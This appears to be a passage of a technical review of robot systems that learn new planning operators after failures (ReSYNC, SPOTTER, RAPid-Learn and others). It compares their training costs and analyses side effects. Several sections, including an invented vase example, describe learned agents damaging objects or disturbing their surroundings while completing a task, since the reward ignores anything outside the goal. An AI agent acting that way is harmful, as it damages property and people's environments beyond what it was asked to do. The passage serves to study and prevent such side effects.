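In another simulated test, the robot learned to turn over an upside-down block on a two-level tower and then had to build three-level towers with different blocks upside down. ReSYNC and recovery alone had both succeeded in over 90% of the training tasks, but in the new tasks ReSYNC succeeded about 80% of the time and recovery alone about 2%.

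The Lego task with the trapped block used a real robot arm, which learned in simulation, over as many as five billion steps, to work the block free. Recovery alone did about as well as ReSYNC on the training task, but when the goal changed, only ReSYNC planned to move the block before trying to insert it. Failures were most common when the arm inserted blocks, which it did with a hand-written controller. The learned skill also failed sometimes, for instance when the gripper got stuck in a gap.

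### When old predicates misread new scenes

After the first stage, the network for IsOpen has been trained on drawers in the positions where pulling leaves them. In the second stage, the robot learns to push a block away from the hammer, and may nudge the drawer into a position that was not in the network's training data. The network may then classify an open drawer as closed, or the reverse. Li, Mishra and colleagues call this *semantic drift*. The planner can then produce a bad plan even if its operators are correct, because it starts from a false description of the scene.

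ReSYNC counters this by retraining the old predicates after each new skill. It first works out how the new skill affects each old predicate and adds the result to the predicate's pattern of +1, −1 and 0. It then continues training the networks on the new scenes before looking for further predicates.

Li, Mishra and colleagues tested this step in Blocked Stacking, with the following success rates after the second stage:

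| Tasks | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, like those in training | 28% | 67% |
| Second stage, unseen | 47% | 84% |
| First stage | 76% | 76% |

The last row supports their explanation, because the old predicates still worked in the scenes the robot had learned them for and failed only in scenes that involved the new skill.

Retraining may not always be enough. Li, Mishra and colleagues conclude that ReSYNC does not forget earlier tasks, and in Icy Transport its results on them hardly changed. But in Cluttered Drawer, after the second stage, success fell from 95% to 74% on the first-stage training tasks and from 96% to 78% on the unseen first-stage tasks. They do not explain this drop, but one possible cause is drift that retraining failed to correct.

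Retraining could also hide a real change. Suppose pushing the block usually doesn't move the drawer but occasionally closes it halfway. If the program gives the push a value of 0 for IsOpen, training penalises the network whenever its output changes during a push. The network can avoid the penalty by classifying a half-closed drawer as open. This is harmless if the robot can still reach inside, but otherwise the planner will rely on a drawer the robot can't use. The published tests measure only whether the robot completes its tasks, so they do not show whether this happens.

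### What the robot still has to be given

ReSYNC relies on a person to design a curriculum of tasks that cause suitable failures in a suitable order. The order may not have to be exact. When Li, Mishra and colleagues reversed the first two stages of Blocked Stacking, success rates changed by at most 6 percentage points. They suggest that a coding agent could design the curriculum by trying tasks in the simulator and examining the failures.

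It also needs a simulator that can reset to any chosen scene, both for practice and for the resampled scenes. With six objects, generating the scenes takes about two hours on a single graphics processor. One benefit of the method is that the robot needs roughly 22 times fewer training episodes than if it learned a new skill for every new failure.

The Gaussian distributions are less essential. Li, Mishra and colleagues also tried generating random scenes instead, keeping those in which the learned predicates had the right values. This raised success on the unseen drawer tasks from 59% to 73%, but the standard method reached 96%. The alternative was also slow and kept some scenes that did not fit.

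Finally, the robot must recognise that it has failed and identify the object responsible. In simulation, the program finds the object by training a rough recovery skill on the ten original failures and then checking which objects experience large forces while the skill runs. A real robot would need another method. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.6 identified the responsible object from images in 89 of 100 cases. The researchers have not yet tested how such errors would affect learning, but if the program chose the table instead of the drawer, the robot would practise with the wrong object in view.

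### Predicates in words

Some gaps in vocabulary are easier to close because the robot already has the behaviour it needs. In *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), for example, a goal may require something to be "heated" while the available action is called "toast". The system matches the terms with a single call to a language model. When goals and actions used different words, it solved 98–100% of the tasks in two sets of problems, while a standard planner solved 44% of one set and none of the other.

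In other cases, the planner lacks a fact about a particular object. For example, a robot may have to try grasping an object to find out that it can't. After a failure, *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to add such facts to the planner's description. The model then revises the plan without reinforcement learning.

A vision-language model can also supply a new predicate. In *TANDEM* (2026), the model defines IsOpen(x) as "x is open" and determines from an image whether it is true. Because the definition does not mention a hammer, the robot needs no resampled scenes to rule out "the hammer is in an open drawer". When the robot lacks a skill, TANDEM's new operator calls on a person to control the robot remotely, rather than having the robot learn the behaviour by trial and error.

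This works well for drawers, because people have a word for what matters about them. It is harder to name the condition a robot creates by wiggling a block until its gripper fits. Li, Mishra and colleagues tried using language-model agents to work out the predicates for ReSYNC's skills, and found that the agents had difficulty interpreting movements without an obvious meaning. They have not yet measured how often the agents fail.

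## How much experience do these systems need?

ReSYNC's robot arm practised for up to five billion simulated steps to learn to free a Lego block from the corner of a box. The robot that Li, Kumar and colleagues trained to open doors on its way to a light switch needed about 15,000 steps. Most other systems fall between these two, and nearly all learned much faster than the agents their designers compared them with.

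In the table, a *step* is one action by the learner, and an *episode* or *trajectory* is one attempt.

| System | Task | Experience | Training stops | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER (Sarathy and colleagues) | Ball in front of a door in a grid | 20,000 episodes | At the end of a fixed allotment | Q-learning without a planner levelled off after 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes |
| RAPid-Learn (Goel and colleagues) | Five changes to a crafting game | 1,300 to 37,300 steps | After 96 successes in 100 episodes | Transfer learning took 68,600 to 808,000 steps or never converged |
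| Bridge policies (Li, Kumar and colleagues) | Doors missing from the planner's model | About 150 trajectories of 100 steps | When rewards level off | All the other methods earned less reward on larger test tasks |
| Bi-Model (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz) | Five changes to moving a can between bins | Tens of thousands of steps | At 80% success or 500,000 steps | Pure reinforcement learning never succeeded |
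| ReSYNC (Li, Mishra and colleagues) | Obstacles in four simulated domains | Up to 500,000 steps per skill in two dimensions, 5 million in three | At the end of a fixed budget | Learning a new skill for each new failure took about 22 times as many episodes |
| Language model with planner (Lu and colleagues) | Lid, peg, box and drawer | Roughly 400,000 to 1 million steps per subgoal | After training on each subgoal in turn | Unguided exploration found no plannable state within 1 million steps in three of four tasks |

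HyGOAL and Bi-Model were tested on the same changes to the can task. According to *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Bi-Model converged 20% faster than HyGOAL, partly because it needed fewer steps and partly because HyGOAL uses a lot of computation to replay experience and plan towards a growing set of goals. The 20% therefore seems to reflect differences in both experience and computing time.

The exploration schedule may exaggerate SPOTTER's apparent 40- or 50-fold advantage over Q-learning. The probability of a random action falls from 0.9 towards 0.05 at a rate that depends on the planned length of the run. Sarathy and colleagues ran the Q-learning agents for two million episodes. If they used the same formula for those runs, the agents were still acting at random about 18% of the time at episode 800,000. With a faster schedule, the agents' performance might have levelled off sooner.

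The Q-learning agents also eventually earned more reward than SPOTTER. Agents earn more in these puzzles by finishing in fewer steps, and SPOTTER divides the task into pieces that may not add up to the shortest route. For example, its published operator starts with the agent holding a key that it then has to put down. Q-learning doesn't divide the task, so with enough practice it finds a shorter route and would eventually work better than SPOTTER for an agent that only ever had to open this one door.

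### RAPid-Learn's results

Goel and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They compared three ways of exploring and two forms of transfer learning, in which an agent first masters the original game and then continues training in the changed one. *Policy reuse* carries over the agent's policy, and *actor-critic transfer* also carries over its estimates of how good each state is. The table gives the number of steps each method took to adapt, averaged over ten runs.

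| Change to the game | Ordinary exploration | Uniform biasing | Bonus for rarely tried actions | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber only from a new kind of tree, using a tap | 37,300 | 32,800 | 28,500 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Axe needed and crafting table on fire, with axe and water in the inventory | 6,930 | 4,560 | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
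| Axe needed, and the agent must find it | 1,490 | 1,300 | 2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| Crafting table on fire, and the agent must find water | 5,120 | 4,400 | 8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
| Trees yield planks but no logs | 1,720 | 2,010 | 6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |

Where transfer learning converged, the fastest version of RAPid-Learn was 38 to 75 times faster than actor-critic transfer and 112 to 428 times faster than policy reuse. One reason is that a transfer agent has to learn the whole task of making a pogo stick in the changed game, whereas RAPid-Learn learns only a new operator where the plan fails and leaves the rest to the planner.

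The table leaves out how each system was prepared before the change. The transfer agents had practised the original game for 247,000 steps (actor-critic) or 1.48 million (policy reuse), with extra rewards for sensible intermediate steps. RAPid-Learn needed no such practice because an engineer had written down the rules of crafting. Including the earlier practice would raise the actor-critic figure in the axe scenario from 98,000 steps to 345,000, but the same practice could help an agent after many later changes, just as RAPid-Learn uses the same operators after every change.

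The fastest learner was sometimes less reliable than a slower one. In the axe scenario, uniform biasing took 1,300 steps and produced a policy that succeeded 85% of the time. The version with a bonus for rarely tried actions took 2,350 steps and succeeded 95% of the time. The extra thousand or so steps would be a small addition for a robot that will use the skill for years.

The figure of 1,300 steps is also surprisingly low. Training stops only after 96 successes in 100 episodes, so the average is about 13 steps per episode. If fetching the axe and breaking a tree takes about five actions, the successful episodes use around 500 steps. The remaining 800 are enough for fewer than three failed episodes of the full 300 steps. Either the agent found the answer almost immediately, or the count excludes some of the practice, such as replaying the plan to reach the failed step in each episode.

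### Why the counts do not give a ranking

The first table does not establish that bridge policies are the most efficient method and ReSYNC the least, partly because the units differ. An episode lasts at most 8 steps in ReSYNC's Rearrange domain, 300 in RAPid-Learn's game and 1,000 in the can task, so a thousand episodes could mean 8,000 steps or a million.

Steps also vary in size. In the can task, a step moves the gripper a short distance. RAPid-Learn's learner can choose "approach tree", which may require the agent to turn several times and cross much of a 12 × 12 grid. A bridge policy can call the planner, which then carries out the rest of the task, and the learner treats all of this as one action.

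Lu and colleagues train three learners at once for each subgoal and drop the worst one every 200,000 steps. If their graphs count the steps of a single learner, a subgoal that takes 400,000 steps uses a million in total, because three learners run for the first 200,000 steps and two for the next 200,000. The drawer task has four subgoals, so the robot would need several million steps. The agents that explored without guidance had only one million, though they just had to find a plannable state.

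Stopping rules add more uncertainty. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz tested each agent on 20 episodes every 20,000 steps and ended training when it reached 80% success, or 16 episodes. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would pass such a test about one time in four. And if one system needs 60,000 steps, a 20% difference is 12,000 steps, less than the gap between two tests. Averaging over ten runs reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

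The systems differ most in the knowledge they start with. SPOTTER has hand-written operators, an executor for each, and a detector for blocked doors. Bridge policies depend on the programmer's rule that the nearest object is the relevant one. ReSYNC starts with fewer predicates and has to learn the rest, so it uses part of its experience to learn what the other systems get from an engineer. Lu and colleagues' robot relies on whatever its language model learned about drawers from text. Nobody has found a way to convert an engineer's work or a language model's training into a number of steps.

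A shared test bed would help with some of these problems. NovelGym, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets researchers build grid worlds, change them in controlled ways, and run both pure reinforcement learning and hybrid agents on the same changes. Using it would standardize the units and tasks, but researchers would still have to agree on how much knowledge an agent may start with, and grid-world results provide little evidence about performance on robot arms.

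### Why exploration is expensive

The learner gets no useful reward until it first succeeds, and it may have to do so by luck. Suppose an agent has six actions and can get past an obstacle only with one exact sequence of k of them. If it chooses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability

1 / 6ᵏ

The chance is 1 in 7,776 for k = 5 and about 1 in 60 million for k = 10. Each additional action makes a first success six times less likely, so the length of the recovery matters far more than the speed of the simulator.

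Real tasks are usually easier. If wrong actions do no lasting harm, the agent can begin the right sequence at any point in an episode. It then needs about 7,800 steps on average to complete a five-action sequence that doesn't partly repeat itself, compared with nearly 39,000 if it has to start again after every five actions. There are also many ways to move a ball out of a doorway. But in some tasks, mistakes can't be undone. An agent that wastes the wood it needs to make a pogo stick, for example, has to wait for the next episode.

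A robot arm moves continuously rather than choosing from six actions, so it has practically no chance of repeating an exact movement. What matters is how much error the task tolerates. This is probably why random exploration worked for Lu and colleagues' lid-on-pot task but not for their other tasks. There it took about 86 seconds, only slightly longer than the 75 seconds the language model and planner needed.

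The systems have several ways to improve these odds.

*Subgoals* break a long sequence of actions into shorter ones. If the agent earns a reward after the second of five actions and learns that part before it searches for the rest, it needs about 6² + 6³ = 252 attempts instead of 7,776. With ten actions and a reward halfway, it needs about 15,600 instead of 60 million. This works only if the agent can find the first subgoal. A bonus for grasping a drawer handle doesn't help an arm that never touches it, unless the arm also earns a reward for moving closer, as in Lu and colleagues' system.

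*Larger actions* shorten the sequence the agent has to find. Suppose a recovery takes eight primitive actions, most of them for walking, so that finding it takes about 1.7 million random attempts. If the agent also has four skills such as "approach tree" and can recover in three actions, the number of possible sequences falls to 10³, or 1,000, even though the agent has more actions to choose from. Goel and colleagues tested this by removing the "approach" skills. In the scenario where the agent has to find water and spray a burning crafting table, the version with ordinary exploration failed to learn a successful policy without them. With the skills, it had learned one in 5,120 steps.

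Handing control back to the planner, as the light-switch robot does once it has opened a door, also shortens the sequence. Li, Kumar and colleagues explore by choosing random actions, less often as training goes on. They expect this to work badly when the recovery itself is long.

*Smaller state descriptions* don't help the agent reach its first success, but they let it apply that success more widely. In a room with 25 cells, an agent with four possible headings can be in 100 combinations of cell and heading. Including a ball that can lie in any cell raises the number to 2,500, and including a key as well raises it to 62,500. A learner that uses a table has to learn each combination separately, even if the key has nothing to do with moving the ball. Bridge policies and ReSYNC both leave out most objects, which reduces the practice needed as long as they keep the right ones.

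### When guidance makes learning slower

Guided exploration makes some actions more likely and therefore others less likely. RAPid-Learn's uniform biasing halves the probability of every action it does not favour. If it favours one of six equally likely actions, that action's probability rises from 1/6 to 7/12, and the probability of each other action falls to 1/12.

Suppose the recovery takes five actions and only one of them is the favoured action. Biasing then lowers the agent's chance of finding the sequence from 1 in 7,776 to about 1 in 35,500, because the agent chooses the four ordinary actions less often. If the favoured action occurs three times, biasing raises the chance to about 1 in 725. So biasing works best when the new actions make up much of the solution. Whole skills also help, since they leave fewer ordinary actions between the new ones.

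In the scenario where trees yield only planks, both forms of guidance were slower than ordinary exploration. With uniform biasing, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but the version with a bonus for rarely tried actions took about four times as many steps as ordinary exploration. The guided versions also learned less reliable policies, which succeeded 86% or 87% of the time, compared with 96% without guidance.

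Goel and colleagues do not explain this, but their rules for guidance suit the scenario poorly. There is no new object for the agent to visit first, and the rules favour the failed operator, which never works again, so the agent spends part of its exploration on an action that does nothing. The task is also easy without guidance, since the agent only has to walk to a tree and scrape it.

Exploration with a bonus for rarely tried actions was slower than ordinary exploration in three of the five scenarios but fastest in the other two, including the hardest. An agent at an impasse cannot tell which kind of change it faces. However, bad guidance added at most about 5,000 steps, while the best guidance saved almost 9,000 on the hardest change.

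### Going back to the moment of failure

All these counts assume that the agent can return to the same failure thousands of times. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot in somebody's kitchen would need help to do it.

This is why, outside a simulator, the number of episodes may matter more than the number of steps. The next table gives rough estimates of how long some of the published training runs would take on one physical robot, assuming ten actions per second and 30 seconds for a person to put everything back after each attempt.

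| Training run | Time spent moving | Time spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge policy: 150 attempts of 100 steps | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |
| ReSYNC, opening a drawer: 5 million steps in attempts of 16 | 6 days | 109 days |
| ReSYNC, freeing a Lego block: 5 billion steps in attempts of 200 | 16 years | 24 years |

The first run would take someone a tedious morning. The second would take months of nonstop work, and the third would not be feasible. The ReSYNC figures are upper limits for one skill, but they explain why Li, Mishra and colleagues trained in simulation, where many copies of the robot can practise at once and a reset takes almost no time. They then converted the arm's policy to work from camera images, because a real arm doesn't have the exact block positions that the simulator provides.

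Resets also hide how serious mistakes can be. RAPid-Learn's agent can use up its wood in one episode and have all of it back in the next. A deployed agent that uses up its wood has failed permanently, and it has learned only that one choice was bad. Random exploration does the most harm when mistakes can't be undone, because the agent has to make such a mistake to learn from it.

Li, Mishra and colleagues deal with this by separating practice from use. During training, the robot can return to any state. In the tests, it gets one attempt and must rely on what it has learned. This is a realistic way to train a robot before delivery, but it assumes that the designers can cause the relevant failures in advance.

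A planner could do some of the resetting. If the robot has dropped a can in the wrong bin and its operators still work there, it can plan to pick up the can and return to where it started. But the robot may need the operators that failed in order to undo what it has done.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Twenty thousand episodes of practice are easier to justify for a skill the agent will use every day than for one it will use once. SPOTTER's operator for moving the ball, for example, needed no further practice when the goal changed in the third puzzle, whereas a Q-learning agent has to practise again for each new goal.

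If learning an operator takes C episodes and the agent uses it in n tasks, it needs C / n episodes per task. An agent that learns each task separately has to repeat the full training every time. The comparison therefore depends on n, which the researchers choose. ReSYNC's factor of 22 would presumably be larger if the test included more kinds of failure, and there would be little to gain if it included only one.

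To reuse a skill, ReSYNC has to practise it and also collect examples to learn predicates from, and it needs more examples as its library grows. In Blocked Stacking, it collected 1,000 trajectories in the first stage, 2,000 in the second and 6,400 in the third, because the examples have to include the new obstacle in combination with the old ones. In Cluttered Drawer, the number rose only from 1,000 to 1,280. If growth like that in Blocked Stacking continued over dozens of skills, collecting examples could account for most of the experience ReSYNC needs.

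How much experience a system saves also depends on how widely it can reuse a skill. SPOTTER's operator works for new goals but not for a door one cell further along, so every new layout requires the full amount of experience again. A bridge policy carries over to other doors of the same kind, so its advantage is larger than the figure of 150 trajectories suggests.

### Learning from demonstrations

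Another way to avoid thousands of failed attempts is to have someone show the robot what to do. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang and colleagues, August 2025) describes a system that learns both the symbolic operators and the policies that carry them out from as few as five demonstrations of a skill.

Five is far fewer than the counts in the first table, and the exploration calculation explains most of the gap. A demonstration of a five-action recovery gives the robot a sequence that it would otherwise find once in 7,776 attempts. The robot also doesn't have to damage anything to learn that a movement is wrong. Months of trial and error are hard to justify for a drawer or a blocked door, where anyone can see what to do and could guide the arm through the movement in a few minutes.

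The two approaches solve different problems, however. A demonstrator has to be present after the failure, know how to get past the obstacle and be able to do it with the robot's body. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, and it can find solutions a person might not think of.

A handful of examples is also weak evidence for an operator's preconditions. If the light was on in all five demonstrations, nothing in them shows whether the skill needs the light. An exploring agent will eventually try the skill in the dark. Demonstrations also show little about recovering from small errors, since a skilled demonstrator rarely makes any. A robot could start from a few demonstrations and then practise, so that it wouldn't have to search for a first success but could still find out where the behaviour fails. It would still need some way to reset the scene, but for far fewer attempts.

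## Do learned operators have side effects that the original model ruled out?

An agent that learns to clear a doorway may also break, move or use up something else in the room. Whether the original planning model ruled this out depends on what "ruled out" means.

A model can rule out a change because none of its operators produces it. The domain that Sarathy and colleagues wrote for SPOTTER has operators for unlocking and opening doors but none for shutting them, so the planner never predicts that an open door will shut. This kind of exclusion may be an oversight. The same domain has no operator for clearing a blocked door, so the planner finds no plan when a ball is in the way. In that case the agent can reach its goal only by doing something the model excluded, so a missing operator can't be taken to mean that the change is forbidden.

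A precondition can also rule out a change by limiting when an operator applies. In the crafting world of Goel and colleagues, the operator for extracting rubber requires the agent to face an ordinary tree while holding a tap. That precondition describes how the world works, but others are safety rules, such as starting a saw only when its guard is closed. Engineers write both kinds the same way, and neither restricts a learner that uses primitive actions. An agent that has an action for pressing the saw's button can use it with the guard open, unless the saw itself prevents this.

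In other cases, the designer may never have represented the change. The light-switch robot of Li, Kumar and colleagues opens doors that its planning model leaves out. It presumably leaves them open, since it gets no reward for going back to close them, and that could be dangerous in a building with fire doors. But the model did not rule this out, because a planner with no fluents for doors makes no predictions about them. A model rules out a change only through its preconditions or by lacking an operator. Missing fluents can do just as much harm, but they affect hand-written operators as well.

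### How side effects get in

The hand-written executors in SPOTTER are programs that walk the agent to an object, and an engineer can write them to avoid furniture. The learner instead combines movements such as "move forward" and "turn left", which the planning domain leaves out. There are too many possible combinations for a designer to check them all.

The learner may also be unable to observe what it damages. A bridge policy observes only the object nearest to the robot when it got stuck. The recovery skills of Li, Mishra and colleagues observe only the object that caused the failure and the failed skill's intended object. If a vase stands next to the door, such a policy receives the same input as it would without the vase, so it behaves the same way. Penalising it for breaking vases would not teach it to step around them, because it can't tell when one is there. Li, Mishra and colleagues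 acknowledge that leaving out other objects can make a recovery fail. But observing so few objects also lets the robot reuse a skill elsewhere, so including more would probably require more training.

The reward does not discourage side effects either, because SPOTTER's learners receive it for reaching a plannable state or a subgoal, regardless of what else happens in the room.

If the new operator listed the side effect, the planner could avoid it when it mattered. SPOTTER's operators will usually not list it, because they are derived by regression from what the rest of the plan needs, not from what the behaviour did. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of scooping jam from a jar, which transfers the jam but also dirties the spoon. An operator derived by regression from a plan for making toast would list the transferred jam. It would mention the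 spoon only if a later step needed a clean one, and then the behaviour would have to end with the spoon clean. HyGOAL, the system that learns to move a can between bins, instead takes an operator's effects from the fluents that have changed by the end of the behaviour. It would record the dirty spoon if the detector had a fluent for it.

### A vase in the blocked-door room

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. SPOTTER's grid has no vase, so the following version is invented.

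Suppose someone adds a vase to the room with the blocked door. The detector recognises a new fluent, intact(vase), and every hand-written operator treats it as static. From where the agent is standing, it can reach its subgoal in six actions if it walks through the vase and breaks it, or in ten if it goes around. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes have these values:

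- Through the vase: 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951
- Around the vase: 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914

Both routes have values above SPOTTER's threshold of 0.9, so either could become an operator. The learner prefers the route through the vase because its value is higher, and it would do so even if breaking the vase saved only one action. If the detour took 12 actions, its value would be 0.895, and only the route that breaks the vase could become an operator.

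A lower discount factor favours the short route more strongly. Li, Kumar and colleagues use a factor of 0.8, which would make the six-action route worth about 2.4 times as much as the ten-action one.

The agent may also break the vase while exploring, whichever route it later prefers. Amodei and colleagues treat harm during learning as a separate problem, which they call *safe exploration*. They attribute side effects to a faulty objective. The learned operator's side effects have that cause, because the learner has found the best solution to the problem it was given.

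Now suppose the goal is both open(door) and intact(vase). None of the four steps in the plan makes a vase intact, so regression carries intact(vase) back through all of them into the subgoal, which grows from seven fluents to eight. The six-action route breaks the vase, and the agent has no way to mend it, so that route earns no reward and the learner goes around the vase.

This only ensures that the vase is intact when the executor stops. That is enough for a vase, because a broken vase stays broken, but not for a garden gate. An agent whose subgoal included closed(gate) could open the gate, let the dog out and close the gate again.

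If the goal is only open(door), a plan can break the vase and still achieve it. An engineer could reasonably have left the vase out of the goal, because no operator in the original domain could break it. Once the agent has learned the new operator, the same goal is no longer safe. The operator's description does not mention the vase, so an engineer could not learn of the risk by reading it.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) similarly warn that people who use learned models may more often write incomplete goals, because they fail to consider all the ways a plan can change the environment. But they also suggest that some learned models describe the world in enough detail that a planner could detect side effects its users had not thought of.

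The systems covered here are unlikely to provide much of that benefit. SPOTTER's vocabulary is fixed, and its new operators list only what the plan needs. ReSYNC, by Li, Mishra and colleagues, learns new predicates but keeps those that improve planning on its recorded tasks. It would be unlikely to keep a predicate for broken vases unless a broken vase interfered with one of those tasks.

### Is the vase unknown or intact?

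Suppose the agent has learned the six-action operator for the goal open(door). The operator's effects do not list intact(vase), so the planner's prediction about the vase depends on how it treats unlisted fluents.

After SPOTTER applies one of its new operators, every fluent that the operator doesn't list becomes unknown. Most planners instead follow the frame assumption, which *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes as minimising change. The table applies both rules to the same operator.

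| | Unlisted fluents become unknown | Unlisted fluents stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the vase | Unknown | Intact |
| Goal: open the door | The planner uses the operator, and the agent breaks the vase | The planner uses the operator, and the agent breaks the vase |
| Later goal: open the door and keep the vase intact | The planner cannot rely on the operator | The planner uses the operator, and the agent breaks the vase |

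Neither rule protects a vase that the goal leaves out, but the rules differ when a later goal includes it. Under SPOTTER's rule, an unknown fluent does not satisfy the goal, so the planner rejects any plan that leaves intact(vase) unknown. If there is no other plan, the agent reaches an impasse and learns again, this time with intact(vase) in the subgoal. Under the frame assumption, the planner returns a plan based on the false prediction that the vase will stay intact. The agent can discover the error by observing the room after the vase has broken.

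SPOTTER's cautious treatment of side effects makes it harder to plan beyond a learned operator. Its published operator lists seven effects in a domain of 146 fluents, so the other 139, including holding(agent, ball), become unknown. The agent has just put the ball down, is facing it and has its hands free, but the planner cannot plan to pick it up again because pickup requires "not holding(agent, ball)" to be known. The planner also could not use two such operators in a row, since each needs 145 fluents to have known values. The detector fills in the missing values only after the agent acts, so the planner cannot use them to plan further ahead.

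Sarathy and colleagues chose this rule because their learned executors cannot check static fluents. If an operator declared intact(vase) static, an accurate executor would not be allowed to stop after breaking the vase. The frame assumption is therefore sound when executors enforce it, but it becomes dangerous when a planner relies on it and the learner was trained without regard to it.

Learned operators can have such side effects in several of the other systems. RAPid-Learn and ReSYNC both use PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, in which fluents not listed in an operator's effects normally stay the same. In RAPid-Learn, the learned executor inherits the failed operator's description, including which fluents it was supposed to leave unchanged.

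ReSYNC learns effects from recorded transitions, but it allows only one operator per skill. Suppose pushing a block away from a hammer also moves a drawer, but only when the drawer is close to the block. A single operator with fixed effects has to predict either that the drawer always moves or that it never does.

### What the experiments show

The clearest published case comes from RAPid-Learn's hardest scenario, in which the agent can get rubber only by placing a tap at a new kind of tree. The agent learned to do this, and RAPid-Learn attached the behaviour to the old operator for extracting rubber. The next step in the original plan, breaking a tree, then failed because the agent was now at a rubber tree, which it cannot break.

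The published operators suggest that the problem arose because the learned executor changes more than the old operator did. The old operator requires the agent to be facing an ordinary tree, and its only listed effect is the extra rubber. Under the frame assumption, the agent is still facing the tree afterwards and can break it for wood. The learned executor leaves the agent facing something else. It also extracts rubber in a position that the old precondition excluded, and it presumably removes the tap from the agent's inventory, which no original operator does.

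So a learned behaviour did cause changes that the original model had ruled out. The harm was slight, since the agent adapted a second time and then finished its pogo stick. The side effect is also borderline, because the agent had to go to the rubber tree to get rubber, though it did not have to end up there. The program may have contributed to the problem, because the published algorithm continues with the old plan after a recovery. A new plan from the agent's actual position might have sent it to an ordinary tree first. The problem showed up only because the next step depended on what had changed.

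RAPid-Learn penalizes irreversible actions only when the planner can no longer find a plan to the goal, so it would not penalize most side effects. An agent that felled two spare trees for no reason but still had enough wood would lose only the usual point per step, as would one that broke a vase.

Li, Kumar and colleagues write in a footnote that restricting the learner's actions would be useful in environments where a robot can do something unsafe, but that this is beyond the scope of their paper.

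A learned operator can also describe the opposite of a skill's real effect. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019), an agent had learned skills for lighting bulbs, and a program generated an operator for each skill. One skill harmlessly lit bulbs 1 and 2, but the operator generated with C4.5, a standard classifier, wrongly described it as turning bulb 1 on and bulb 2 off. A planner using this operator might choose the skill to turn bulb 2 off, or avoid it when bulb 2 had to stay lit. A different classifier produced the correct operator.

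These are isolated cases, and no published study appears to have measured how often operators learned after a planning failure cause side effects, or whether they cause more than hand-written ones. The main experiments measure rewards, success rates and training steps. Li, Mishra and colleagues describe a real robot arm whose gripper hit a box because its camera images were misaligned, but they present this as a failed recovery and do not count disturbances in successful runs.

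The test environments also contain little that an agent could damage. In SPOTTER's room, the worst the agent can do is probably leave the ball or key somewhere inconvenient. The lack of reported side effects is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

This gap may exist partly because research on side effects has had little contact with research on symbolic planning. According to *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, work on side effects had paid little attention to symbolic planning and had, with few exceptions, dealt with Markov decision processes and similar models, often using reinforcement learning.

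The nearest measurement comes from *RoboPRO* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle objects among obstacles. It measured both success and unsafe contact for three learned control policies, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA. All three had lower success rates when unsafe contact counted against a run, so some runs completed the task but involved a collision. Even in uncluttered scenes, the policies had contact rates of 0.09 to 0.15 with furniture and secondary objects. Clutter mainly added contact with objects along the robot's path. In one example, a robot knocked over a bottle while carrying another object.

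These policies have no operators and did not learn to recover from planning failures, so the rates may not apply to the systems covered here. The results do show that learned behaviours can complete a task and still disturb other things, and that a policy can succeed more often without being less safe. In clutter, π0.5 succeeded most often, and it had the lowest overall contact rate. The agent in the vase example has to choose between speed and care, but a policy that controls the arm more precisely may improve on both.

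*RESETTLE* (2026), which describes a recovery method for learned robot policies, gives examples of disturbances that the robot missed or detected too late. In one, the robot knocked a bowl out of position while putting cream into it. This did not trigger a recovery because the method relies on disagreement among the policy's proposed actions, which can remain consistent after something has gone wrong. In another, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and the recovery began only after the arm had moved on.

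### Hand-written operators have side effects too

One reply is that any planning model has this problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model is incomplete, whether handwritten or learned, because no modelling technique can capture everything in a complex environment.

The hand-written operators in these experiments support the reply. SPOTTER's hand-written pickup operator presumably clears the doorway when it lifts the ball, but its description rules out that change. In RAPid-Learn's published domain, the operator for crafting a tree tap requires at least four planks but subtracts five, so an agent with exactly four could plan to make a tap and end up with minus one plank.

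Hand-written behaviours can also take the shortest route. RAPid-Learn's skill for approaching an object, for example, uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It would walk through a vase just as the learner does, unless someone had marked the vase as an obstacle.

A learned behaviour may be better tested than a hand-written one, because the agent has usually practised it thousands of times. If the system derives the behaviour's effects from observation, it can also record changes that an engineer would have forgotten to write down.

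The reply is right that learned operators should not have to be perfect when hand-written ones are not, but this does not mean the two are equally risky. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid vases can mark them as obstacles once, and every skill that uses the same map will go around them. A learner that gets no reward for leaving a vase intact has to learn to avoid vases separately for each behaviour, and has no incentive to do so.

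Learned behaviours are also harder to review. A person can read a short program for walking to a door and consider what it might bump into, but SPOTTER's learned executor is a table of action values, and RAPid-Learn's is a neural network. The symbolic descriptions may not help much, because SPOTTER's can be very long and still wouldn't list a broken vase as an effect.

The risk can also grow as the agent learns. The SPOTTER domain has about a dozen hand-written operators, so an engineer can consider all of them when writing goals. An agent that learns after each impasse keeps adding operators, and each new one may be able to change something that earlier goals left out because no operator could change it when they were written.

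## How can such side effects be detected or prevented?

A designer can guard against side effects by changing the operator's description, the learner's reward, how plans are chosen, or which actions the agent is allowed to take. The agent may break a vase while exploring, long before it has a useful policy, and the finished operator may break one every time it runs. If the agent practises in a simulator, only the finished operator can do real damage. A robot that practises in somebody's kitchen can do damage at both stages, and most remedies do not prevent damage during learning.

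### Recording what a behaviour changes

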